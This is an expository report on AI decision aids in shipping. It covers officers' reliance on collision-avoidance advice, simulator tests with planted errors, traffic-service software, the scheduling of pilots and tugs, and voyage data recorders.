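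Students in the earlier study accepted 89% of the recommended right turns but only 63% of the left turns. They had learned that a ship giving way should pass behind the other, and a left turn went against that rule even when the aid calculated it was safer. A licensed officer has a better reason to be suspicious of such a turn, since the officer on the other ship expects everyone to follow COLREG.

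In the 2025 experiment, the researchers made the aid account for the collision rules and told the students this in advance. Compliance rose, and the students manoeuvred more safely. But the researchers had changed both the aid and the instructions, and they compared these students with a different group from the earlier study, so they cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the explanation.

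In a second experiment, some students also saw how confident the aid was in each recommendation, but this brought no benefit. Students followed the aid less on hard problems, because it made more mistakes on them and lost their trust. The researchers had expected students to rely on it more for these problems.

In both experiments, the students' ratings of how much they trusted the aid were only weakly related to how often they followed it. Questionnaires like the Antwerp one may therefore be a poor guide to behaviour, because people who report moderate trust may follow nearly all of an aid's advice or hardly any of it. We can infer little about mariners from the students' error rates, because mariners have years of training and normally have minutes to decide.

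### Taking over, and watching several ships

The handover times in the previous section were assumptions. *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, a 2025 survey of 47 master mariners by Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, provides some evidence on real ones. The survey covered occasions when a junior officer had called the master to the bridge. A master resting in a cabin is in much the same position as the crew of a ship with an unmanned bridge, since both must form a picture of the traffic from scratch.

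| | Average time |
|---|---|
| To reach the bridge and understand the situation, emergency | 2.9 minutes |
| The same, routine call | 6.1 minutes |
| The same, most stressful call remembered | 3.1 minutes |
| Time available in that most stressful call | 8.1 minutes |

On average, the masters had five minutes to spare even in their most stressful case. But some needed as long as 10 minutes in an emergency, more than the average time available. Designing for the average master would leave the slower ones too little time. Experience made no difference to the times the masters gave.

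Of 37 masters describing their most stressful call, 27 found the officer's briefing effective during the handover, but only 18 thought the same of the alarms and messages on the bridge. An unmanned bridge would have no officer to give a briefing, so the master would depend entirely on the alarms and messages.

The volunteers gave all these figures from memory, and a sample of 47 cannot represent the world's masters. The times include the walk to the bridge, which an operator already at a workstation ashore does not have to make. Wróbel and colleagues cite research in which somebody already in the control room took around 20 seconds or more to take over. A ship at 20 knots sails nearly a mile in the 160 seconds between a 20-second takeover and a three-minute one.

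Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, tested takeovers in a simulation. Their 32 participants were either navigators or video gamers. Each first dealt with a critical event that the software had detected and handed over, and then with one that they had to notice for themselves. The researchers varied four other conditions:

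- one vessel to supervise, or three
- 20 seconds to respond, or 60
- 5 minutes of passive monitoring beforehand, or 30
- decision support available, or not

Participants performed worse with three vessels, with only 20 seconds, and without decision support. Neither navigators nor gamers did better overall. Longer monitoring affected boredom but had only a minor effect on performance. That result may not hold for a four-hour watch at night, since the longer monitoring lasted only half an hour.

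The small sample also limits the conclusions. Five conditions with two settings each make 32 combinations, or one participant per combination on average. That is enough to estimate the overall effect of each condition. It is not enough to establish whether decision support makes up for having two more ships to watch, which a company would need to know when deciding how many ships to give each operator.

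Zhang and colleagues describe a "six-ships concept", in which one operator supervises up to six vessels in quiet open water and spends about ten minutes an hour on each. That schedule fills the hour, so a single four-minute handover would delay the checks on the other five ships. The same review finds that current displays make it hard to monitor even one uncrewed vessel. *Foundation models on the bridge* (December 2025) reported that no known demonstration had shown one operator supervising several vessels with acceptable performance in realistic conditions. Until one does, operators should start with one ship each.

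Experiments also leave out what people learn from using a system every day. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* reports interviews with navigators on two ferries, the Korsvika and the Vikhammer, who described moving from hands-on navigation to a "backup" role. They praised how the automatic system docked the 1,400-ton Korsvika in thick fog, but complained that it nagged and sometimes did "weird things". A crew that knows when a system behaves strangely may catch mistakes that a test subject would miss, but it may also have grown so used to the system working that it no longer checks.

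### Why a low override rate proves little

Officers who accept every recommendation without looking would override none of them, so a company that finds a 1% override rate in its logs can't conclude from that rate alone that the software is good and the officers are supervising it properly.

Suppose that three officers each receive 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong.

| | Overrides | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice refused |
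|---|---|---|---|
| Officer A accepts everything | 0 | 50 of 50 | 0 of 950 |
| Officer B checks each recommendation | 50 | 10 of 50 | 10 of 950 |
| Officer C overrides at random | 50 | 48 of 50 | 48 of 950 |

Officer A has the lowest override rate and the worst automation bias. Officers B and C both override 5% of the advice, which is the share that is wrong, but B catches 40 of the 50 mistakes and C catches only two. A company that set a target override rate could not tell B from C, and might encourage officers to refuse some advice just to reach the target.

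Telling the two errors apart requires knowing which recommendations were wrong, and ordinary voyages seldom reveal this. If an officer rejects a recommended turn and the ships pass safely, the turn might have been safe too. If the officer accepts a bad turn, the other ship may move out of the way and hide the mistake. Experts can review recorded encounters, but they are least likely to review those where an officer accepted wrong advice and no trouble followed.

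### A test with planted errors

In a simulator, researchers avoid this difficulty by deciding in advance which advice is wrong. They can present the same encounter to different navigators with different recommendations. The earlier crossing example, in which own ship must give way, provides four versions. The passing distances apply if own ship acts as soon as the 12-minute alarm sounds and the other ship holds its course and speed.

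| What the software recommends | Resulting CPA | What the navigator should do |
|---|---|---|
| Turn 30 degrees to starboard | 0.96 miles, passing behind | Accept |
| Turn 10 degrees to starboard | 0.15 miles | Refuse and make a larger turn |
| Turn 30 degrees to port | 1.65 miles, crossing ahead | Refuse, because of the COLREG rule on crossing ahead |
| Nothing, because it has missed the other ship | 0.28 miles | Notice the ship and act without advice |

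The 10-degree turn tests whether the navigator checks the size of a manoeuvre as well as its direction. The turn to port gives the largest passing distance (CPA), so a navigator who checks only that figure will accept it. The last version tests whether the navigator keeps a lookout when the software gives no advice, which a record of accepted and refused recommendations would not show.

Several experienced mariners should judge each version independently beforehand, and the researchers should drop any version the mariners disagree on. One group of navigators should handle the same encounters without advice. If 20% of navigators accept the 10-degree turn but 15% of the group without advice choose an equally small turn, most of the problem is the navigators' seamanship rather than the software's influence.

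The researchers then calculate two rates:

Automation bias = wrong recommendations accepted / wrong recommendations shown

Undue rejection = right recommendations refused without good reason / right recommendations shown

The words "without good reason" matter because several manoeuvres can be safe in the same encounter. The three mariners who declined the head-on manoeuvre in the study by Jose and colleagues wanted to use the radio first, which may have been good judgement. A refusal should count as an error only if the navigator's own manoeuvre turns out less safe than the recommended one. The researchers should also record how long each decision took, since even a correct refusal doesn't help if it comes too late for the navigator to act.

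Wrong advice should be rare in the test, as it would be at sea. If half the recommendations are wrong, navigators soon become suspicious and check everything. But when errors are rare, the test needs many encounters to measure automation bias precisely. Thirty navigators who each handle 20 encounters, two with wrong advice, provide only 60 chances to observe it. If they accept the wrong advice 12 times, the rate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 32%. Pharmer and colleagues planted an error in one of every eight recommendations that called for a turn, which is a reasonable compromise.

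The two rates also make it possible to weigh a change in the display. Suppose that the software is wrong once in 100 recommendations, and that a new display reduces automation bias from 50% to 20% but raises undue rejection from 2% to 5%. For every 1,000 recommendations:

Wrong recommendations no longer accepted = 10 × 0.30 = 3

Additional right recommendations refused = 990 × 0.03 ≈ 30

The new display is worth having if accepting wrong advice is, on average, more than ten times as harmful as rejecting correct advice. That is plausible in open water, where an officer who rejects a safe manoeuvre usually has time to make another. In a narrow channel there may be only one safe manoeuvre, and rejecting it could be just as dangerous as accepting a bad one.

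People behave differently when they know they are being tested, so simulator studies probably understate automation bias. Researchers can reduce this problem by placing the system's errors late in a long, quiet session, when attention has dropped. They should also retest crews after several months of using the system at sea, because navigators who have seen it work many times may check it less carefully than those who are new to it.

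## Traffic monitoring and the dispatch of pilots, tugs and berths

A vessel traffic service monitors every ship in its area but does not steer them. When its software detects a danger, an operator ashore has to pass the warning to an officer on the bridge before any ship turns. Dispatch software acts earlier. It proposes which ship gets a pilot, a tug and a berth first, and so influences which ships meet in the channel.

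### What a traffic service may tell a ship

Liverpool opened the world's first harbour surveillance radar in July 1948. As radar and radio improved, some people in shipping feared that shore stations would take over the master's job, according to IMO's overview *Vessel Traffic Services*. IMO answered in its 1985 guidelines that decisions on navigation and manoeuvring stay with the master. The current guidelines, resolution A.1158(32) of December 2021, keep that principle.

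The binding rule, SOLAS regulation V/12, requires governments to arrange a traffic service where they judge that traffic volume or risk justifies one, and to follow IMO's guidelines wherever possible. They may make its use compulsory only within their territorial sea, which extends at most 12 nautical miles from the coast, or 48 minutes' travel for a ship heading straight in at 15 knots. Farther out, the service can call a ship but cannot require it to take part.

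Under the 2021 guidelines, a traffic service provides information, manages traffic, and responds when an unsafe situation develops. Its operators use four kinds of message.

| Message | Example | What the master must do |
|---|---|---|
| Information | A tanker will leave the oil pier at 10:20 | Take it into account |
| Warning | The ship is heading for shallow water | Take it into account |
| Advice | Wait until the tanker has cleared the bend | Consider it, but may decline |
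| Instruction | Do not enter the channel | Comply, unless safety or protection of the sea requires otherwise |

An operator needs authority under national law to give instructions. IMO's 1997 guidelines added that an instruction should state the result and leave the course and engine orders to the master or pilot. This is because an operator ashore doesn't know how the ship is answering its helm or whether its engine can go astern. If shore software proposes a 30-degree turn to starboard, the operator should normally tell the ship which vessel to keep clear of and let the master or pilot choose the turn.

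An instruction is also useless if nobody on board hears it. On Kairit, the ship whose chief officer fell asleep, staff in two countries noticed the danger and called the ship for more than half an hour without an answer.

The wording of a message matters because a crew may pass through several countries' traffic service areas in one voyage. In IMO's *Draft Assembly resolution*, Australia, Brazil, China and other governments proposed replacing the 1997 text because parts of it had become ambiguous and officials and mariners disagreed about what it meant. They wanted to reduce the risks of traffic services following different procedures. Software could bring that problem back if one port's system presents a message as a warning and another's presents the same message as advice.

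### How shore software detects danger

A collision alert ashore can use the same CPA and TCPA calculation as a ship's, but the centre has to run it for every pair of vessels:

Pairs = n × (n − 1) / 2

Forty vessels make 780 pairs and eighty make 3,160, so doubling the traffic in the same area roughly quadruples the pairs and may quadruple the alerts. Many close approaches in a port are also deliberate. Pilot boats come alongside moving ships and tugs make fast to them, so the software has to recognise these jobs or the operator will get an alarm for each one.

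The shore centre can combine several radars, see around a headland and know which berth each ship is bound for, so it can tell that a ship will turn at the next buoy. But it needs more time to act than a ship does. In the earlier crossing example, a 30-degree turn had to take effect within 4.5 minutes of the 12-minute alarm to leave half a mile between the ships. If the operator takes one minute to assess the alert and one to reach the ship by radio, the officer takes one to check and order the turn, and the ship takes one to settle on its new course, only 30 seconds remain. One unanswered call can use up that time, so a traffic service needs longer alarm limits than a bridge does.

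The technology company Fujitsu and the Maritime and Port Authority of Singapore (MPA) ran a two-year field trial of a program that detects collision risks between ships and predicts where they will concentrate. Maritime Professional's *Fujitsu, MPA to Curb Ship Collisions* calls these areas "dynamic risk hotspots". A hotspot forecast lets the operator act before any two ships are in trouble, for example by holding a ship at the entrance for ten minutes. Such forecasts are hard to assess, because if the operator holds the ship, nobody learns whether a near miss would have followed.

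A program can flag odd behaviour by applying fixed rules, such as an alert when a ship enters a prohibited area or misses a turn on its declared route, or by comparing each ship with past traffic. If ships average 9 knots round a bend, with a standard deviation of 1 knot, a ship doing 5 knots is four standard deviations below the average. It may have lost engine power or be waiting for its pilot.

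Statistical limits produce false alerts even on a perfectly ordinary day. If a port has 300 ship movements a day and the program checks speed and course at 20 points on each, it makes 12,000 comparisons. With normally distributed data, 0.27% of them fall more than three standard deviations from the average:

12,000 × 0.0027 ≈ 32 alerts a day

To cut that number, the program can require two unusual signs together, such as low speed and a drift towards the bank, but it will then flag some real engine failures later.

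A dragging anchor is a matter of geometry. An anchored ship swings around its anchor, and its AIS antenna stays within a circle of this radius:

Radius = √(chain length² − height of bow above seabed²) + distance from bow to antenna

With 200 metres of chain, a bow 40 metres above the seabed and an antenna 150 metres behind the bow, the antenna swings around the anchor in a circle with a radius of 346 metres. It can therefore move almost 700 metres when the wind reverses, even though the anchor has held. A program that sounds an alarm whenever the ship moves 100 metres would give false alarms at many changes of wind or tide. Drawing the alarm circle around the anchor avoids this, but the program needs the position where the crew dropped it.

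In a strong wind the ship lies at the downwind edge of the circle, so a real drag soon takes it outside. At two knots it moves 62 metres a minute and passes a 30-metre margin in half a minute. However, a ship that reports itself at anchor broadcasts its position only every three minutes unless it moves faster than three knots, so it may drift 185 metres between reports. If another ship lies half a mile downwind, the crew has 15 minutes from the start of the drag to get the engine running, and the reporting delay can take up three of them. Shore radar can track the ship between reports.

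The calculation depends on a correct antenna position, which an installer enters into the AIS unit. SOLAS requires a yearly test that the unit holds the right fixed data. Amendments that IMO adopted in May 2026 will extend this test to the new VHF data exchange system. The surveyor can use a traffic service for the live radio check. The test doesn't ensure that the draught or destination is correct, since the crew types these in for each voyage and may forget to update them.

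### Systems in use and on trial

Singapore has been testing such tools for years. An early project with IBM tried out three of seven planned modules, according to Ship Technology. The three modules detected ship movements automatically, analysed rule infringements and recognised when a pilot boarded. In April 2024 the MPA gave three companies 15 months to build prototypes of a new traffic management system, according to Shipping Australia's *Singapore to deploy A.I. to boost navigational safety* (2024). One of them was Kongsberg Norcontrol. Kongsberg's *AI-Enabled Next Generation Vessel Traffic Management System in Singapore* lists identifying traffic hotspots among the planned features.

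The MPA began a pilot programme in parts of the port's busiest waters in April 2026. *Targeting Efficiencies* (Davison, 2026) reports that the system uses radar, AIS and weather data to predict ship movements, identify possible collisions and suggest routes, and that it can also forecast berth needs. The MPA reports that initial results show "potential" to reduce waiting times by up to 15%, and it expects to finish the rollout by late 2027.

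That figure is weak evidence, because "potential" and "up to" describe what the system might achieve in the best case. Even a 15% reduction would cut an average wait of two hours by only 18 minutes. Waiting times in 2026 also depended on how shipping lines rearranged their schedules around the crisis in the Middle East. Shorter waits also don't show that the system improves safety. For others to judge the collision alerts, the MPA would need to publish how many dangerous encounters the system flagged, how many it missed and how many alerts were needless.

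Dangerous situations that the traffic system missed are hard to find, but another Singapore scheme may help. Xinhua's *Singapore launches maritime safety initiatives* (2026) reports that two industry bodies launched a confidential channel for reporting near misses in August 2026. Analysts could check whether the traffic system had raised an alert before each reported near miss. They would need the time and place, which a confidential report may leave vague to protect the person who sent it. Also in August, the MPA announced that it had begun using a command system that gives its officers a live view of port activities and risks.

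Other ports have bought similar tools. *AI breakwater intrusion system launched* (Bylett, 2026) reports that the port of Taichung in Taiwan has installed a system at its signal tower to detect intrusions at the breakwater entrance. Busan in South Korea has deployed an AI-based collision prevention system, according to *Busan port deploys AI-based collision prevention system* (Henry-Fellows, 2026). The Turkish company HAVELSAN operates an AI-supported traffic system in Northern Cyprus, according to *AI-Powered Maritime Traffic System Enters Service* (Halldale, 2026). These launches show that ports want such software, but they are not evidence that it prevents accidents.

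Singapore's MPA also plans wider trials of uncrewed craft from the second half of 2026, partly to spot anomalies and hazards in busy water (*Strengthening Maritime Competitiveness and Operational Excellence*). The craft will supplement patrol boats and shore sensors, but they will also add to the traffic that operators have to watch.

### What a dispatch program needs to know

Watching traffic and planning it are separate jobs. A port planner decides where and when ships dock (Naval Today, *Like air traffic controllers, but on the water*, 2026), while the traffic operator deals with moving ships. In many ports, pilots and tugs also have their own dispatchers. A scheduling program needs information from all of them.

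| Input | Who usually knows it first | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival time | The ship and its agent | Weather, or a late departure from the last port |
| Draught, for the tide | The ship | Extra cargo or ballast |
| Pilots' rest hours and qualifications | The pilot organisation | An earlier job that overran |
| Tug power | The tug company | A breakdown |
| Free berth | The terminal | Slow cargo work or a crane fault |

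Some inputs must be calculated. The tide a ship needs is its draught plus the clearance the port wants under the keel, minus the charted depth. A ship drawing 12 metres, with a clearance of 1.2 metres and a charted depth of 11 metres, needs at least 2.2 metres of tide. The port can then look up when the tide will be at least that high, which gives the ship's tidal window.

Tug power depends on the wind. A rough figure for the force of a wind blowing straight at a ship's side is:

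Force = ½ × air density × side area × wind speed²

A wind of 10 metres per second exerts about 38 tonnes of force on a large container ship with 6,000 square metres of side above the water. At 14 metres per second, the force is 75 tonnes. One tug with a 60-tonne pull could hold the ship at 10 metres per second but not at 14, so a schedule that was safe in the morning may need another tug by noon if the wind strengthens.

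Pilots need rest as well as a licence for the size of ship. IMO's 2003 recommendations on pilots, resolution A.960(23), call for them to be adequately rested and alert. National or local rules usually set their hours. If a job overruns by two hours, the pilot's next job may have to start two hours later or go to another pilot.

The port of Rotterdam says, in a statement Davison quotes, that terminals have more flexibility to plan around limited cranes and quay space when they get arrival information earlier. A ship that learns of a delay a day ahead can also slow down and save fuel instead of anchoring outside the port.

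### How the program chooses an order

A common objective is to minimise the total weighted waiting time:

Cost = sum of (weight × waiting time)

A ship's waiting time runs from when it is ready until its job starts. The weight is how much each minute of that ship's delay matters. The program must also stay within limits that no weight should override: a tug team can do only one job at a time, the pilot must have had enough rest, the berth must be free, and the ship must move within its tidal window.

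Even a small port has too many possible schedules to check by hand. One tug team can serve ten waiting ships in 3,628,800 different orders. A dispatcher therefore can't confirm that the program has found the cheapest order, but can check whether the proposed order is possible.

Suppose one tug team is free at 10:00 and two ships are ready. Ship A has a weight of 3 and needs the team for 60 minutes. Ship B has a weight of 1 and needs it for 30 minutes.

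| Order | A waits | B waits | Cost in weighted minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0 minutes | 60 minutes | 3 × 0 + 1 × 60 = 60 |
| B, then A | 30 minutes | 0 minutes | 3 × 30 + 1 × 0 = 90 |

The program proposes A first. With one team and no time limits, a shortcut is to divide each ship's weight by the length of its job and start with the highest result. A scores 3/60 = 0.05 and B scores 1/30 = 0.033.

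But B must start by 10:45 to catch the tide, and the program doesn't have that deadline. Perhaps B loaded extra cargo overnight and now lies 20 centimetres deeper, but the program used yesterday's draught and calculated a latest start of 11:09. A start at 11:00 would then have looked safe. The tide is falling by half a metre an hour, so the extra 20 centimetres make the latest start 24 minutes earlier, at 10:45.

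The dispatcher, who has just heard this from B's agent, rightly overrides the program and sends the team to B. If A went first, B would miss the tide, and if the next window opened at 18:00, B would wait 480 minutes. The true comparison is therefore 480 weighted minutes against 90. With the correct limit, the program would also have proposed B first.

But on the program's original figures, the override looks like a mistake that added 30 weighted minutes. A port that scored its dispatchers on those figures would penalise this dispatcher for a correct decision. The log should therefore name the missing constraint, who reported it and when, rather than just give "operational reasons". Somebody can then correct the draught in the system, or add a field for the latest start if the system has none.

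### What the dispatcher approves

In a well-designed system, the program's schedule is a proposal until a dispatcher approves it. The dispatcher then sends the times to the pilots, tugs, terminal and ships, and each confirms that it can meet them. A master can still refuse to sail if the ship isn't ready or the wind is too strong.

The approval screen should help the dispatcher find a wrong input. For each ship, it could display the planned start, the latest possible start, the limit that determines the latest start and the age of the data used to calculate it. Ship B's entry would have shown a start at 11:00, a latest start of 11:09 and a draught from the day before. With only nine minutes of margin and day-old data, the dispatcher would have had good reason to call and check the draught.

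As on the bridge, a low override rate is weak evidence that dispatchers are checking the system's proposals. A port can test them by planting errors in those proposals, such as omitting a tide limit or assigning a pilot who has not had enough rest. During the test, dispatchers should be able to phone for the missing information, as they would at work.

### Rescheduling after delays

A delay forces the dispatcher to choose again, usually without knowing how long it will last. Suppose that B develops an engine fault just before 10:00 and its crew hopes to fix it by 10:40. The tug team can wait for B or start on A. Counting both ships' waiting time from 10:00, the outcomes are:

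| Decision | What happens | Cost in weighted minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Start A at 10:00 | B misses the tide | 480 |
| Wait for B | B starts at 10:40 and A at 11:10 | 3 × 70 + 40 = 250 |
| Wait for B | B isn't ready by 10:45, so A starts then | 3 × 45 + 480 = 615 |

Waiting is the better choice if the chance p of a repair by 10:40 is high enough:

250p + 615(1 − p) < 480, so p > 0.37

The dispatcher should hold the tugs if B has at least a 37% chance of being ready. The program can do this arithmetic, but somebody who has talked to B's engineer has to estimate the chance that B will be ready. An idle tug team looks wasteful to anyone who sees only the tug company's schedule, so the dispatcher should tell the company why the team is waiting.

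Clusters of ships are harder to absorb than single delays. If one team serves four ships for an hour each, no ship waits when they arrive an hour apart, but when all four arrive together they wait 0, 1, 2 and 3 hours, or six hours in total. *Speech by Dennis Tan Lip Fong on Transport Motion* cites the transport ministry's account of severe "bunching" at Singapore in 2026, when container ships arrived in unpredictable clusters after their owners had reshuffled schedules and dropped calls in the Middle East. A program trained on ordinary traffic may predict arrivals badly in such a period, when the port most needs the forecasts.

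People can't follow a schedule that changes every minute, even if a program can recalculate it that often. When a change arrives, a pilot may already be in a taxi, and a crew may have started the engine. Ports can limit the disruption by freezing about the next two hours of the schedule, so that only the dispatcher can change them. The program can also apply a penalty for every start time it moves, but if the penalty is too high, it will keep a plan that no longer suits the weather.

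### Where responsibility can slip

Ship B's draught shows how information can get lost even when everybody has done part of the job. The ship's officers calculate the new draught and tell the agent, who tells the terminal because it needs the figure for the mooring. The port's scheduling program still has the old figure, the pilot organisation assumes that the port has checked the tide, and the tug company has been told only when to arrive. The pilot discovers the problem on boarding, when the tugs are already busy with ship A.

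Separate schedules create another gap. If the port moves a departure from 10:00 to 10:30 but the tug company's system doesn't import the change, the tugs arrive early and leave for another job at 10:30. Each organisation has followed its own approved plan. A shared plan should therefore have a version number, and each party should confirm the version as well as the time.

Some ports use a coordinator. The Hamburg Vessel Coordination Center, a privately run joint venture, helps the port authority, shipping lines, terminals and pilots plan arrivals and departures. Davison reports that port calls there passed 6,800 in 2025. A coordinator can see conflicts that no party could see alone, but the parties may also wrongly assume that it has checked something, such as the tide. They need to agree in writing which of them supplies each fact, which of them checks it, and who may approve a schedule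 when a fact is missing.

The master or the pilot makes the final check on board and can stop an unsafe departure. But refusing at that stage is hard because the tugs are alongside, the berth is promised to the next ship, and the crew may face questions from the company. A dispatcher who relies on the master to reject an impossible plan leaves the hardest decision to the person under the most pressure.

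### How commercial pressure enters through the weights

Weights have legitimate uses. A ferry with 500 passengers or a ship with spoiling fruit may deserve priority over an empty bulk carrier. But a single weight can decide the whole order. In the example without the tide limit, sending A first gives a weighted delay of 60 times B's weight, and sending B first gives 30 times A's weight, so A goes first whenever its weight is more than double B's. If B's weight is 1 and A's shipping line persuades the port to raise its ships' weight from 1.9 to 2.1, A moves ahead of B, and the schedule looks as neutral as before.

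The objective also allows a ship to wait indefinitely. If a new ship like A arrives every hour, B never gets the tugs, because each new arrival scores higher. A port can prevent this by setting a maximum wait or by increasing a ship's weight in the objective as it waits.

The most dangerous mistake is to let the program trade a safety limit against delay. If a pilot's missed rest carries a penalty of 100 points, and delaying a ship of weight 3 by 40 minutes carries 120 (3 × 40), the program assigns the tired pilot. A manager can cause this without ordering anyone to break the rest rule, just by raising an important customer's weight. Rest hours, tide and tug power should therefore be hard limits outside the penalty calculation. If no schedule satisfies them all, the program should alert the dispatcher rather than relax one without notice.

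Combining dispatch with traffic monitoring raises a similar concern. Singapore's new system is meant to reduce both waiting times and collision risk. An orderly flow of ships often does both, but the two aims conflict when an operator wants to hold a ship for ten minutes to keep it out of a crowded bend. A port that judges the system mainly by waiting time makes it harder for operators to order such holds. It should therefore report holds ordered for safety separately from other delays.

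Outsiders could detect most of these problems if ports published their weights and recorded who changed them. The argument against full publication is that some weights reflect confidential contracts, and shipping lines that know the formula may try to exploit it, for instance by declaring ships ready too early. A port could instead disclose the weights to its regulator and publish average waiting times by type of ship.

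### Which rules apply ashore

The MASS Code covers ships and their remote operations centres. IMO defines traffic services, ports and pilots as third parties, which deal with an autonomous ship but take no part in operating it, so the duties fall on the ship and its remote centre. The ship's remote centre should have reliable communication with third parties, and its alert system should help the relevant parties judge which alerts are urgent. When a remote centre takes part in anchoring, towing or mooring, its operators need enough information and control to work safely with tug crews and people on the quay.

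Pilotage may be difficult to arrange for a crewless ship. Read literally, the Code's rule that the master should be on board whenever anyone else is means that a pilot who boards an otherwise empty ship needs a master there too. The company would have to send one out for the harbour passage, or the port would have to allow pilotage from ashore. The resolution adopting the Code expressly allows governments to add their own safety measures for such ships. Singapore has opened a trial area in its port waters, where NYK tested the autonomous car carrier Elder Leader in April 2026, according to *Opening address by Mr Murali Pillai, Senior Minister of State*.

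A remotely operated tug could come under the Code because a tug is a ship, but most harbour tugs are below the Code's threshold of 500 gross tonnage.

SOLAS V/12 and the national laws implementing it govern vessel traffic services. Under the 2021 guidelines, each government should name a competent authority to authorise the organisations that run these services and ensure that their staff are qualified. In Australia, the maritime safety authority, AMSA, has a leading role. It reissued its national rules, Marine Order 64, to match the guidelines, according to its *Vessel traffic services newsletter issue 21* (2022). In the EU, Directive 2002/59/EC requires member states to make ships follow the rules of traffic services in their territorial seas. The AI Act may add duties for the software.

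The UK Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *MGN 401 (M+F) Amendment 3 Navigation* (2022) gives harbour authorities guidance on both vessel traffic services and local port services. A local port service passes on information about berths, weather and movements, but doesn't need staff who can deal with a developing traffic situation. If such a port buys collision-warning software, the screen will show dangers that nobody on duty has the training or authority to handle. The port should either upgrade its service or tell ships that it does not monitor them for collisions.

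IALA, the international organisation for lighthouse and traffic-service authorities, publishes more detailed guidelines on setting up a traffic service, including *Provision of a VTS* (2021), and on operating procedures. These bind a centre only where national rules or its licence require them. Neither SOLAS V/12 nor the 2021 guidelines set a minimum detection rate or a maximum number of false alerts for traffic-centre software, so a port has to write those figures into its own contract with the supplier.

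Dispatch falls mostly under national and local law. The British Pilotage Act 1987, for example, requires designated harbour authorities to decide what pilotage their waters need and to provide it. EU Regulation 2017/352 lets larger ports set minimum requirements for towage companies, such as equipment and qualifications. Port by-laws may fix how many tugs a ship needs in a given wind. These rules govern the people and the boats, but they generally let the port decide how a computer ranks the ships.

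Lawmakers are starting to look at the gap. On 3 November 2026, Singapore's parliament debated a bill to amend its 1996 port authority act. CNA's *Dennis Tan on Maritime and Port Authority of Singapore (Amendment) Bill* (2026) reports that Tan supported innovation but warned against accountability gaps, and called for clear lines of liability as autonomous vessels become more common. Another member, Lee Hui Ying, asked for the right amount of human intervention, according to CNA's *Lee Hui Ying on Maritime and Port Authority of Singapore (Amendment) Bill* (2026). Both were speaking about autonomous vessels, but a scheduling program that sends an ordinary ship out on a falling tide raises the same questions about liability and human intervention.

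## What is recorded, and how to show it was not altered

After a collision or near miss, an investigator needs to know what the software recommended, what the officer saw and did, and whether anybody changed the data afterwards. Large ships already carry a voyage data recorder, or "black box", which stores most of what happens on the bridge but not the reasons for a recommendation. A ship with advisory or autonomous software needs a second record, called a decision log, to store those reasons.

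### The voyage data recorder

IMO's *Adoption of Revised Performance Standards for Shipborne Voyage Data Recorders (VDRs)* (2012) covers recorders installed since 1 July 2014. The recorder runs without any action by the crew and stores, among other things:

- date, time, position, speed and heading
- conversation on the bridge and VHF radio calls
- the picture on both main radar displays and on the electronic chart in use
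- all AIS data
- the mandatory bridge alarms
- orders to the rudder, engines and thrusters, and how each one responded

It keeps the data in three places, so that at least one copy should survive an accident.

| Copy | Location | Covers at least the last | Stays readable after recording stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed capsule | On deck, protected against fire, shock and deep-sea pressure | 48 hours | 2 years |
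| Float-free capsule | Floats clear if the ship sinks | 48 hours | 6 months |
| Long-term unit | Inside the ship, within easy reach | 30 days | No set period |

The recorder may overwrite older data. IMO's *Amendments to the Performance Standards for Shipborne Voyage Data Recorders (VDRs)* (2021) added a satellite distress alert to the float-free capsule, which must also send locating signals over at least seven days.

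If the ship loses all electrical power, the recorder only has to keep recording audio from the bridge microphones, for two hours. Investigators may therefore hear the officers discussing another ship during the blackout but have no radar recording of it.

### Who owns the data and who saves it

Under IMO's 2002 guidelines (circular 1024), the shipowner owns the recorder and its data at all times. During an investigation, the investigator has custody of the original and must give the owner a copy at an early stage. The owner must supply any instructions needed to decode the data. Liberia Maritime Authority's *Voyage Data Recorder, SVDR and Casualty Investigations* (2023) reproduces the guidelines in full.

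An investigator can rarely reach the ship before the recorder starts overwriting, so the owner's standing orders must ensure that somebody on board saves the data. If the crew abandon ship, the master should preserve the data if time allows. The Maritime and Port Authority of Singapore's *Voyage Data Recorder (VDR/S-VDR) and Casualty Investigations* (2024) makes the master responsible for saving the data on Singapore-registered ships and adds the procedure to emergency drills. If the recorder breaks down, the crew must report the fault and have it repaired before leaving port, or before leaving the next port if the ship is at sea.

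Maritime Professional's *London P&I Club Warns on Failure to Preserve VDR Data* (2014) reports an insurer's finding that some masters had not taken the steps to save data, or had not recognised that an incident made the data valuable. A near miss is especially easy to overlook because nothing is broken. If someone on the other ship complains five weeks later, even the 30-day copy may be gone. Software could reduce this problem by locking the relevant hour of data whenever two ships pass closer than a set distance.

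The 2002 guidelines cover only the recorder on the ship. A supplier of AI navigation software may keep its data on its own servers, in its own format. An owner who wants to use that data after an accident should therefore ensure that the purchase contract provides access to it and the means to decode it.

### Why the recorder cannot explain a recommendation

In the earlier crossing example, the recorder would show the radar picture, the officer's helm order and the rudder's response, but it might not show the collision warning. The standard covers mandatory alarms and those that pass through the bridge alert management system, so it may not cover warnings from an optional product with its own screen. An investigator might then hear a buzzer on the bridge audio without learning what the screen displayed.

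The standard also has no item for the software's tracks, its alarm limits or the manoeuvres it rejected. The recorder stores the maker and version of each connected sensor, but not necessarily those of the program that interprets the sensor data. Two versions of a program could recommend different turns from the same radar picture, and the recording would not show why.

IMO allows makers to store extra items if these do not interfere with the required ones. A supplier could therefore send each recommendation to the recorder, which would timestamp it with the common clock and store it in the protected capsules. This would be a cheap improvement for existing ships, though the capsules may lack room for everything an investigator needs.

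A recording can also be an accurate copy of wrong information. *Spectrum of Liability* (Longo, Merlo and colleagues, 2026) describes a ship that lost its GPS signal in the Red Sea. Its electronic chart kept plotting an estimated position based on the last known one. Hours later the ship ran onto a coral reef at 11.3 knots. Outside tracking data showed that it was more than 40 nautical miles from the position on the chart, which a recorder would have stored as displayed.

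Longo and colleagues point out that bridge recordings contain only what the receivers produced after decoding a signal, which is not enough to reliably distinguish jamming from a faulty receiver. They therefore built a prototype that stores the raw radio signals alongside the instruments' output, so that experts can decode the signals again later. Raw signals take up a lot of storage, about 346 gigabytes a day for one radio channel sampled a million times a second at four bytes per sample. A ship could keep the last two days of recordings and lock them after an incident.

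### What the MASS Code adds

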